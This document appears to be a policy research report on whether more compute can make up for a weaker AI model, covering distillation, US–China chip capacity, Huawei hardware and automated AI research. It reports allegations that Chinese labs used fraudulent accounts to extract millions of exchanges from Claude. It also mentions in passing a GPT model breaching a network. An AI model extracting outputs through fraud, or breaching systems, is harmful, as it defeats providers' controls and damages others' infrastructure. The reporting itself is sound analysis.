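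In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, models trained on the weaker model's data reasoned wrongly no more often than the others, as judged by Gemini 1.5 Pro, even though that data contained more errors. But this was after a single round of training, and errors have more chances to build up over many rounds.

Without an answer key, the weaker model lost its advantage in the Gemma2 comparison. More than 65% of the solutions from each Gemma2 model had wrong final answers. Filtering them with a language model judge reduced this to about 25%, but training on the stronger model's data still worked slightly better. Gemini 1.5 Flash's data remained better than Gemini 1.5 Pro's. Without filtering, though, two of the three models trained on Flash's solutions did better with five solutions per problem than with 35, probably because the larger set contained more wrong ones. A follower without a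 good checker can therefore make its model worse by generating more data.

### Training on a rival's outputs

A follower with access to the leader's model can also use that model's answers as training data. This is a form of distillation, which Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) defines as training a less capable model on a stronger one's outputs. Developers commonly distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

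Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives results for versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
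| Distilled 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smaller models came close to R1 on MATH but fell well short on GPQA's science questions. Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. It thinks a several-fold reduction is plausible across a broad range of abilities, though the evidence is weak. Distilled models may also be tuned to particular benchmarks and do worse elsewhere.

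#### What American companies and agencies allege

In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) reports that by September Anthropic had alleged five campaigns with nearly 200 million exchanges, 151 million of them by Alibaba. Later that month OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

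Three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went further in a joint advisory in September 2026. They named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. Some of the advisory's dates conflict with model release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out after that period.

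These amounts of data could matter, since Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distill R1 and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. But nobody has shown how much the data improved the Chinese models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector.

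The gap between American and Chinese models doesn't settle the question either. In *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the American think tank SCSP traces the gap on an Epoch AI index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. SCSP warns that benchmarks can't separate the effect of distillation from that of Chinese engineering. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 158. The American agencies allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If they are right, a model trained partly on the leader's outputs remained somewhat behind it.

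#### Why distillation mainly helps a follower catch up

Distillation teaches a model to do what its teacher already does. In *Ask to Distill* (2026), a student model scored about 35% on one programming benchmark, slightly above its teacher's 33.7%, but scored below its teacher on two others. To go well beyond the leader, a follower needs another source of improvement, such as its own training loop with a reliable checker.

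Distillation also takes time. Epoch AI gives the example of a three-month training run, during which the leader keeps improving. The leader can also keep its best model for itself or selected customers. Blocking access completely is harder, because a follower can buy other people's conversations with the model (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

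### When the follower has more compute

Epoch AI asked how laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up. They can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or train on the leaders' outputs, which is called distillation. Only inventing better methods could put them ahead, and Epoch AI doubts that they invent faster than richer rivals, which can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Copying also helps the leaders, who read their rivals' papers too. Distillation helps the poorer laboratories more than the leaders, but probably reduces a tenfold disadvantage only several-fold.

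Most of these arguments reverse for a follower with more compute than the leader. It can run more experiments, and it gains more from methods that work best in large training runs. If it has ten times the leader's compute and still has a worse model, it must be using that compute less than a tenth as effectively or be unable to use most of it for training.

A follower's worse methods may be a temporary problem. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and that several laboratories built reasoning models within months of o1. A follower with more compute than the leader could use distillation to get near the leader's level, and could then use its extra compute to improve further.

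Chips unsuited to training are a harder problem to solve. Training works best on chips in one data centre, but Forethought points out that inference is much easier to spread across several. A follower with scattered chips could therefore use them to generate and check attempts at problems, and train the model on a smaller, well-connected cluster.

### Many copies doing AI research

A follower can also use copies of its model as AI researchers to look for better training methods. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company's agents did three days' work for every day its human researchers worked.

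OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models.

Anthropic used a different measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) adds that Claude did none of the measured work fully on its own. The estimate is based on about 15,000 tasks, and Claude itself rated how much of each task AI had done.

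#### Quantity or quality

Some evidence suggests that more agents help. OpenAI's researchers often run several agents at once, and the researchers now contribute code faster and run more experiments. Retrying can also make up for some failures. If the March agents had a 23% chance of success on every task, at least one of three attempts would have succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 46% for a single attempt by the October agents. But a person would often have to work out which attempt had succeeded, and the chance of success is unlikely to be the same for every task.

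Other evidence suggests that better agents matter more than extra copies. Extra copies can't explain why agents' success rate per task doubled at OpenAI, or why Claude went from helping with research tasks to leading many of them. OpenAI also notes that people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. If agents can't do this well, running more of them gives the same people more results to assess.

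Experiments also limit progress. Epoch AI finds that they take most of the compute at AI laboratories, and agents need chips too. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per researcher has grown far less than token use. On balance, the figures suggest that judgement and experiments limit progress more than the number of agents does, but they don't prove it, because the companies changed their models, tools and number of agents at the same time.

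A follower with plenty of chips may therefore gain more by running larger experiments than by running more agents. Extra agents should help most with research whose results a program can score, such as making training code faster. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the overall benefit of running more AI researchers was perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected it to grow within a few years.

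## Who holds the compute and who holds the best models

Extra inference compute helps a follower most when it has more chips than the leader. No country was in that position in late 2026, because the United States had both the best models and several times as much compute as China. Among companies, Google comes closest. It owns far more chips than either Anthropic or OpenAI uses, but most are used for other work, and it rents some to Anthropic.

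Few companies publish how many chips they have, so most of the figures below are estimates. Analysts usually count chips in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic with that of Nvidia's H100. This measure leaves out memory.

### The United States and China

In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), Dan Wang put American computing capacity at roughly seven times China's. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that China had access to about 4.6 million H100-equivalents in October 2026, including about one million that its companies rented abroad, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). Five American developers together used about 6.1 million at the end of 2025, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). IFP also estimates that the United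 States has about 16 times as much compute for training as China.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, projects how the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all the compute available to Chinese firms could change under two scenarios. In the first, the American government lets Chinese firms rent chips through large American cloud companies. In the second, it enforces strict controls on rental, smuggling and sales.

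| American policy | US advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese chip production grows quickly | In 2030, if it grows slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed rental | 7× | 3× | 5× |
| Strict controls | 12× | 5× | 17× |

Rhodium Group expects a policy somewhere between the two. Even in the projection most favourable to China, the United States has three times as much compute as China in 2030.

The difference also shows at individual sites. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation in November 2026 (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The researchers counted the cooling units on each building in satellite images to work out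 how much computing equipment it could support, then inferred which chips were inside from estimates of Huawei's sales. Of the other Chinese sites they examined in depth, only two were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

China is mainly short of advanced chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates that American data centres will have 56 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026 and Chinese ones over 24. These figures aren't limited to AI, but they give the US about 2.3 times China's power capacity, a much smaller lead than its sevenfold lead in compute.

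#### How far behind Chinese models are

Most recent estimates put the best Chinese models six to nine months behind the best American ones. Wang gives that whole range, and IFP estimated about 6.5 months in October. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the lag could reach nine months as the United States tightens controls on chips and distillation. A Stanford study from April 2026 concluded instead that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead", according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview the same month, so the study probably doesn't cover that model.

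Open-weight models lag by about the same amount, because the best of them are Chinese. In a July 2026 interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire described Moonshot's Kimi K3 as the best open-weight model and probably the most capable Chinese one. Moonshot claimed that Kimi K3 performed about as well as the best American models, such as Claude Fable, but McGuire disputed this, citing a joint assessment by the American and British governments.

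China's lag of six to nine months is short for a country with a seventh of the compute. American agencies attribute the short lag to distillation, but Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports that analysts also credit more efficient methods.

The United States has better models than China and more compute, so using inference compute to improve results widens its lead. If a Chinese model needs ten times as much compute per task to match an American one, and Chinese companies have a seventh as much compute as American companies, they can do only one-seventieth as many tasks at equal quality.

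### Export controls and rented chips

American export controls limit a chip's processing performance but not its memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same logic die as the H100 but more and faster memory, so it is better at inference, as IFP explains. Both chips exceed the limits almost tenfold, but since January 2026 the American government has considered applications to sell the H200 to China. Sellers must show that the sales don't harm American buyers, and customers must make the chips available for independent testing in the United States.

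Chinese companies could also legally use chips they were not allowed to buy by renting them in other countries. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an American agency began to map this practice after the release of Kimi K3. In October, IFP projected that rented chips would grow from one million H100-equivalents (about 22% of China's total) to 2.8 million in 2027 (about 32%). These numbers are especially uncertain because, as *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out, cloud providers don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers.

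In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting compute. According to Rhodium Group, the rule also requires licences for five countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, from which chips are likely to reach China. If the rule ended all rental and Chinese companies found no replacement, IFP's projection for 2027 would fall from 8.8 million H100-equivalents to 6 million.

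The controls limit how many copies of a model Chinese companies can run, but not how many copies of Chinese models run worldwide. Companies elsewhere can run open-weight models such as Kimi K3. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) notes that American chips and cloud services help these models spread. An American company with plenty of chips but no strong model of its own can therefore also be a follower, by running a Chinese model.

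### Huawei's substitute for better chips

Huawei makes the same kind of substitution in hardware by connecting more chips to make up for weaker ones. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks, while a standard Nvidia system links 72 chips in one rack. Cottier and Bye rate Huawei's 910C chip at 0.76 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's B200 and B300 at about 2.5. By those figures, a CloudMatrix with 910C chips has about 292 H100-equivalents and an Nvidia rack has about 180, so Huawei gets 1.6 times the peak arithmetic performance from more than five times as many chips.

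Communication takes up a larger share of the effort as a group of chips grows, much as it does in a team of agents. Epoch AI describes a system of 8,192 chips that Huawei planned to ship in late 2026. Its network can't let all the chips exchange data at full speed at once, so neighbouring chips communicate much faster than distant ones. The system works well only if software keeps the heaviest traffic between neighbours, and Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

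A system of many lower-performance chips is better suited to some work, such as running models that are divided into parts called experts and use only a few of them for each token. Many large models are built this way. Spreading the experts over many chips means each chip stores and runs fewer of them, which partly makes up for its lower performance.

#### The energy cost

Weaker chips also use more electricity for the same arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site's computing equipment had 170 megawatts of power capacity in November 2026, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. OpenAI disclosed its power capacity, but the other figures are estimates. By this comparison, Huawei's chips need nearly twice as much power. The true difference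 is larger if OpenAI's figure includes cooling, which Horinger's does not.

China has enough electricity to accept this extra power use for a while. It could grow with Horinger's next building, which Epoch AI projects will add 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 megawatts by early 2028, or about 3.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The building will probably use Huawei's 950DT chip, which has only about half the H100's arithmetic speed but reads its memory slightly faster. The building should therefore be better at generating text than its H100-equivalent count suggests.

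#### Too few chips to make up the difference

Huawei would need to make many more chips than Nvidia to offset their lower performance, but it makes fewer. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, compared with 5.9 million Nvidia chips, equivalent to 23 million. Somala and Bye (2026) summarise this in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* as roughly 25 times less total compute. McGuire reached a similar conclusion in the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. He assumed that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, but its total compute output would still fall from 4% of Nvidia's to 2% because Nvidia's is growing faster.

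High-bandwidth memory is the main bottleneck. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stock of foreign memory in 2026. About half of Huawei's chips that year will be the 950PR, whose slower memory reads only 1.6 terabytes per second, less than half the rate of an H100. Huawei designed the 950PR mainly for processing prompts.

Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's when price is taken into account. Epoch AI assumes that a Huawei 950DT costs about $20,000 and an Nvidia B300 about $40,000. At those prices, both provide about 0.2 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth per dollar, though the B300 provides more than three times as much arithmetic per dollar. A Chinese company that mainly wants to generate text may therefore pay little more per token than a company using B300s, if it can get the Huawei chips and its software uses them well.

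### Five American developers

American developers rank somewhat differently by compute than by model quality. The table gives estimates from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) of the compute each developer used at the end of 2025 and the compute its company owned, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Owned by the company | Used for the developer's AI work | 90% confidence interval for use |
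|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | very little | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | about 5 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | very little | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2.3 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | at least 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

In May 2026 Epoch AI described Anthropic and OpenAI as the two leaders in language models. It thought that DeepMind was behind both in agentic coding and that Meta was spending heavily to catch up. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had used about one and a half times as much compute as Anthropic. DeepMind had probably used more than Anthropic too, by a factor of about 1.3, although the intervals overlap too much to be sure. DeepMind therefore probably combined somewhat more compute with a somewhat weaker model, but its advantage was far smaller than the tenfold or hundredfold increases in many experiments on inference compute.

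These advantages may not have lasted through 2026. Forecasts cited by Epoch AI put OpenAI and Anthropic at five to six gigawatts of power capacity each by the end of the year.

#### Why owned compute is not usable compute

Google could have a much larger advantage if it gave all its chips to DeepMind. Its five million H100-equivalents were about four times what Anthropic used. But about half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies and runs Gemini models for business customers. DeepMind shares the rest with other Google services, such as systems that recommend content. Meta used about half of its compute for recommendations in mid-2025, according to outside estimates.

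The developers also have customers to serve. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half of its compute to serve about a billion users and the other half for research and training, so extra inference on a difficult problem would compete with both uses.

Some chips are also not yet running. Companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only 16 million were operating if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. Power limits how many chips an owner can run, so computing capacity also depends on how efficient the chips are. OpenAI roughly tripled its power capacity in 2025 but quadrupled its computing capacity, because newer chips do more with the same electricity. The difference between chips, such as the GB300 and the H200, can be even larger for inference.

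Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle could in principle run very large numbers of weaker models on their chips, but they rent many of those chips to OpenAI or Anthropic. Epoch AI does not know how much compute Amazon and Microsoft use for their own models.

#### Renting chips to a stronger rival

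SpaceX has gone furthest in renting out compute that its own AI developer could have used. In 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion per year, more than it spent on compute in 2025. SpaceX also rents capacity to Google and has kept building. By November 2026 Colossus 2 alone had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Cottier and Bye's comparison with Horinger. That is nearly as much as Anthropic used in total at the end of 2025.

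Google has made a similar choice on a larger scale. It supplies chips to Anthropic, and in April 2026 the two companies agreed on a multi-gigawatt expansion.

SpaceX and Google could have used these chips to run their own models for longer or in more copies. A likely reason they rented them out is that a company with a better model can earn more from each hour of chip time, so it can offer a price that a company with a weaker model finds hard to refuse. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying SpaceX well above the usual price. The agreements don't prove that extra inference would have been less useful to the owners, since both companies also have investors and building costs to consider.

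If the leaders keep outbidding others, followers will have less compute left to rent. In a simplified example from Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI together start with 20% of the world's AI compute, increase theirs 33% faster each year than the world as a whole, and have about 80% within five years.

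## Whether a follower with more compute can offset a better model

A country could have the most compute but only the second-best model, although none does now. This would happen, for example, if a Chinese developer overtook its American rivals while the United States kept most of the chips. Researchers disagree about which country would then have the advantage.

### The argument from numbers

Lennart Heim, in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), compares AI systems to employees who work remotely. Heim credits the United States with roughly ten times China's compute and concludes that it can employ about ten times as many AI workers, in fields from drug discovery to AI research itself. (A chart in the same commentary gives the two countries 77% and 12% of total compute, a ratio of 6.4.)

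Heim uses a factory analogy to explain why China can still build good models. A company with few production lines can make an excellent product, but not in large numbers. Training one model takes only a fraction of a country's compute, so a shortage of chips limits the number of copies more than their quality. Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones in 2025 but thought this would matter less than the gap in compute.

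In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) uses a similar argument to claim that the United States could safely slow its AI research. With nine times China's compute and models of about equal quality, it could put several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker. If China used half its compute for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for everything else as China. Parrack expects extra compute to help less in research, where 3.5 times the compute makes progress only about 1.9 times as fast. At that rate, ten times the compute would make it a little over three times as fast.

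Both arguments start from models of similar quality, so they don't show how large a gap in quality numbers could offset. Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues, in *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*, propose a formula that does allow for differences in quality:

deployed intelligence = intelligence per watt × usable power,

where usable power is the smaller of the power a country can deliver to its chips and the power those chips can draw. A follower with half the leader's intelligence per watt and ten times its usable power would have five times as much deployed intelligence. But because the formula multiplies the two quantities, it assumes that enough power can make up for any shortfall in quality, which is the point in dispute.

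### The argument that models converge

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, give a reason to expect gaps in quality to shrink. They start from a standard estimate of how a language model's loss, its average error in predicting text, depends on training compute C:

loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155).

The 1.7 is the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove. Ten times the compute removes about 30% of the rest. As models improve, the rest shrinks, so the same tenfold advantage lowers the loss by less.

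Gundlach and colleagues compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one that increases its spending about 3.6-fold each year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold per year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. The gap in loss between their models widens at first, but by the researchers' formula it peaks after a little over three years and then narrows, even though the gap in spending keeps growing. With an older estimate of how loss depends on compute, the peak comes after about ten years. The researchers expect the same pattern for inference compute if it can replace training compute at a steady rate.

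Their evidence from real models is mixed. The best models costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens narrowed the gap with the best models overall on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam for language models. When the researchers compared models by size instead, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) qualifies the same research group's earlier conclusion. It proves that if two developers both keep gaining compute exponentially, the gap between their models always shrinks toward zero on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers. On a measure without a limit, the gap can last forever. For example, suppose a model's error rate per step is proportional to the removable part of its loss. The model of a leader with ten times the training compute then makes about 30% fewer errors per step and can do tasks about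 1.4 times as long with the same chance of success, however good both models become. Users will eventually see little difference between the two models on any one fixed task, but those who want to hand over ever longer tasks will keep preferring the leader's.

Direct contests are another exception. A chess program on any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, but a stronger program can still beat a weaker one. If a contract or a battle goes to whichever side does better, even a tiny lead in quality can be enough to win.

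Evidence also suggests that a follower with more compute wouldn't stay behind for long. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Training compute accounted for 80% to 90% of the best models' performance on MMLU-Pro, and developers' private methods for much less. If this still holds, a follower that can use its extra chips for training should be able to catch up. Whether extra compute can offset a better model would then matter mainly while the follower is catching up, or if its chips are suitable only for inference.

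### The argument that quality is irreplaceable

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an economic model to make the clearest recent case against relying on more copies to make up for a worse model. Tadepalli points out that standard models of research add up the work of all researchers, so they imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

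Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, of which AI can do a share α and only people can do the rest. The tasks are complements, so extra work on one only partly makes up for a lack of work on another. With a fixed human staff L, research output can never exceed

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)),

however many copies of the AI there are. Here σ measures how easily work on one task can replace work on another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. The table applies the full model to a follower whose AI can do half of the tasks and a leader whose AI can do 60%. Those two shares are only illustrative.

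| Side | Tasks its AI can do | AI labour (human staff = 1) | Research output (people alone = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 60% | 100 | 9.0 |
| Follower | 50% | 100 | 5.5 |
| Follower with ten times the compute | 50% | 1,000 | 5.8 |
| Follower with unlimited compute | 50% | unlimited | 5.9 |

Ten times the compute raises the follower's output by only 6%, because its human staff already limits the work. Being able to automate another tenth of the tasks raises output far more.

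This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that tasks are complements, which is plausible for research but not for sorting documents. The second is that more inference compute never lets a model do a new task. However, repeated attempts and longer runs sometimes make new tasks possible, at least where a checker can recognise success.

Tadepalli's estimates also suggest that a shortage of AI labour may hold back AI research more than a shortage of ability, at least on recent trends. For AI research to keep accelerating with no more chips or people, the range of tasks AI can do and the amount of work it does per chip must both grow fast enough. In 80% of Tadepalli's simulations, work per chip was the tighter limit.

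Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls model intelligence the most important part of the competition between the United States and China. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, the Chinese government would have had first access to a system that finds software flaws and combines them into attacks. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells leading models and supports stricter export controls. It concedes that China could overcome a deficit in intelligence by putting slightly weaker models to use faster and more widely.

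*The free world must prevail*, an older essay from *Situational Awareness*, compares a lead in AI to the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition had no clear advantage in troops, tanks or artillery, yet it defeated the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. But the essay puts the coalition's lead at 20 to 30 years, while current leads in AI are months. The analogy works only if the leader can use those months to achieve decades of military research, which the essay expects superintelligent AI to make possible. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal lead in models would become military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and logistics would stop mattering.

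*From AGI to ASI* (2026) takes a position between these views. It argues that running more copies doesn't make any one of them more intelligent, but that a large organisation of copies might be far more capable than its members. It leaves open whether enough quantity eventually produces a leap in quality.

### A worked rivalry

Suppose the leader trained its model with ten times the follower's training compute, and the follower has ten times the leader's inference compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate that ten times the training compute would raise a score of 50% on MMLU-Pro to about 69%, and a score of 90% to about 95%.

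Exchange rates of about 1.15 to 1.4 imply that the follower needs 14 to 25 times the leader's inference compute per task to get equal quality. If it has ten times the leader's total inference compute, it can do 40% to 70% as many tasks at that quality. It needs no extra compute per task on easy tasks that both models do well at the first attempt, so it can do ten times as many of those. It can't do tasks that are too hard for its model, however much compute it uses.

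Real work mixes all of these. The table assumes that tasks arrive in fixed proportions, that the leader uses one unit of compute on each, and that the follower skips the tasks it can't do. The proportions are illustrative, not measured.

| Easy for both | Follower needs 14–25 times the compute | Beyond the follower | Follower's volume (leader = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9% | 1% | 3.1–4.6 |
| 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.9–1.5 |
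| 20% | 40% | 40% | 0.6–1.0 |

Even in the first row, the harder 9% of tasks use more than half of the follower's compute. If the follower can do every task, it does more work than the leader as long as fewer than 38% of tasks are hard for it when hard tasks take 25 times the compute, or fewer than 69% when they take 14 times.

These volumes weight every task equally, so they are misleading for a project that succeeds only if every part succeeds. The follower could have people do the parts its AI can't do, but then the number of people it employs would limit its output, as in Tadepalli's model.

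#### When the leader spends more per task

The leader can respond by using more compute on each task. If both models gain equally from extra compute and the leader goes from one unit per task to ten, the follower must go from 14–25 units to 140–250 to match it. Both sides then do a tenth as many tasks as before, so the follower still does 0.4 to 0.7 times as many as the leader.

The leader doesn't need to do this on every task. If it uses ten units of compute on each of the most important tenth of its tasks and one unit on each of the others, it needs 1.9 times as much compute to complete the same number of tasks. With a fixed amount of compute, it therefore completes about half as many.

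To match the leader on a single decisive task, the follower needs 14 to 25 times as much compute as the leader uses on it. The follower has only ten times the leader's total compute, so it can match the leader only if the leader keeps its use on the task below a threshold of 40% to 71% of that total. The follower can therefore win an important contest that the leader neglects, but probably not one that is the leader's top priority.

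The follower does worse still if the leader's model gains twice as much from each tenfold increase in compute. The follower then needs 1,400 to 2,500 units per task to match a leader that uses ten, and its volume at equal quality drops to between 4% and 7% of the leader's.

The follower does best when the leader's results have already levelled off. Suppose the leader reaches its highest possible score on a task with 1% of its compute. The follower can reach the same score with 1.4% to 2.5% of its own, if its model doesn't level off first, and the leader can't pull ahead by using more compute. Results level off when a task can be finished, such as finding a proof, which only has to be done once, or when the leader's model stops making progress, as GPT-5.4 did on SWE-Bench Pro. But the leader can then move its compute to harder tasks, where its results may still be improving.

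### Converting a lag into compute

Analysts more often describe a follower as some number of months behind than as having a tenth of the training compute. Falling prices offer a way to convert one into the other. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost fell about 13-fold per year. A follower whose methods are m months behind therefore pays about

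13^(m/12)

times as much as the leader for the same result. A four-month lag comes to 2.4 times the cost and a nine-month lag to almost seven times.

How quickly costs fall depends on how new an ability is. The cost of reaching a given score fell at a rate of 75-fold per year just after the first model reached it, but only 4.7-fold per year two years later.

| Yearly fall in cost | Four-month lag | Six-month lag | Nine-month lag |
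|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7-fold (older abilities) | 1.7× | 2.2× | 3.2× |
| 13-fold (average) | 2.4× | 3.6× | 6.8× |
| 75-fold (newest abilities) | 4.2× | 8.7× | 25× |

At the average rate, a follower with ten times the leader's compute could do about 4.3 times as much work as the leader if it lags by four months, and about 1.5 times as much if it lags by nine. This is less than the tenfold advantage on easy tasks in the worked example, which assumed that both sides use the same compute on each one. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) argues that open-weight models threaten the leading companies less than it seems, because frontier models are also getting cheaper to run at any given level of performance. A leader can handle easy work with a small, efficient model and save its best one for the rest.

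The conversion is rough because prices don't measure compute directly. Part of the fall in prices comes from cheaper chips, which a follower can often buy too. If chips improve 1.4-fold per year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, the remaining fall is about 9-fold per year, and a nine-month lag equals about five times the compute. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for new abilities. A follower that runs its own model doesn't pay that premium, so the figures for the newest abilities are probably too high.

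Other estimates differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls of 3.2-fold on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam and 24.5-fold on MATH-500, as well as a range of 10-fold to 1,000-fold from earlier work by Epoch AI. To offset a nine-month lag, a follower would need 2.4 times the compute at the first rate and 11 times at the second. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates ten times the compute with a lead of one to two years, whereas a 13-fold yearly fall would make that lead about 11 months.

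The 13-fold figure and the exchange rate describe the same gap, so multiplying them would count it twice. The worked example's 14 to 25 times corresponds to a lag of 12 to 15 months. China's lag is shorter, but China also has less compute. Freedom Frequency gives a lag of six to nine months and a sevenfold American advantage in compute. With those figures, American companies could do roughly 25 to 48 times as much work as Chinese ones at equal quality.

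These conversions apply only to abilities the follower already has. A score has no price until some model reaches it, so before then there is nothing to convert. If the leader's model learned to do something last month, a follower nine months behind may be unable to do it at any price. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, never broke into the Zero Energy network that GPT-6 Astra breached, and the fall in prices gives no estimate of how many more attempts it might have needed.

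### Four kinds of work

For **mass analysis and administration**, volume probably matters more than model quality. Dunnmon and colleagues report that models with fewer than 20 billion parameters correctly answered 88.7% of about a million ordinary questions from users. Those were single questions rather than long case files, but much of the work of sorting messages, forms and records is similarly short. This case resembles the first row of the worked example, where the follower does three to five times as much work as the leader.

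The number of mistakes also grows with volume. At the same error rate, a system that reads 100 million files gets about 11 million wrong. An agency that owes people accurate decisions would need many staff to correct these mistakes, while a government looking for dissidents might not care about them. Anthropic warns that AI could free authoritarian governments from their dependence on human enforcers. China's government, which Anthropic notes already uses AI to censor speech and track ethnic minorities, didn't need the world's best model to do so.

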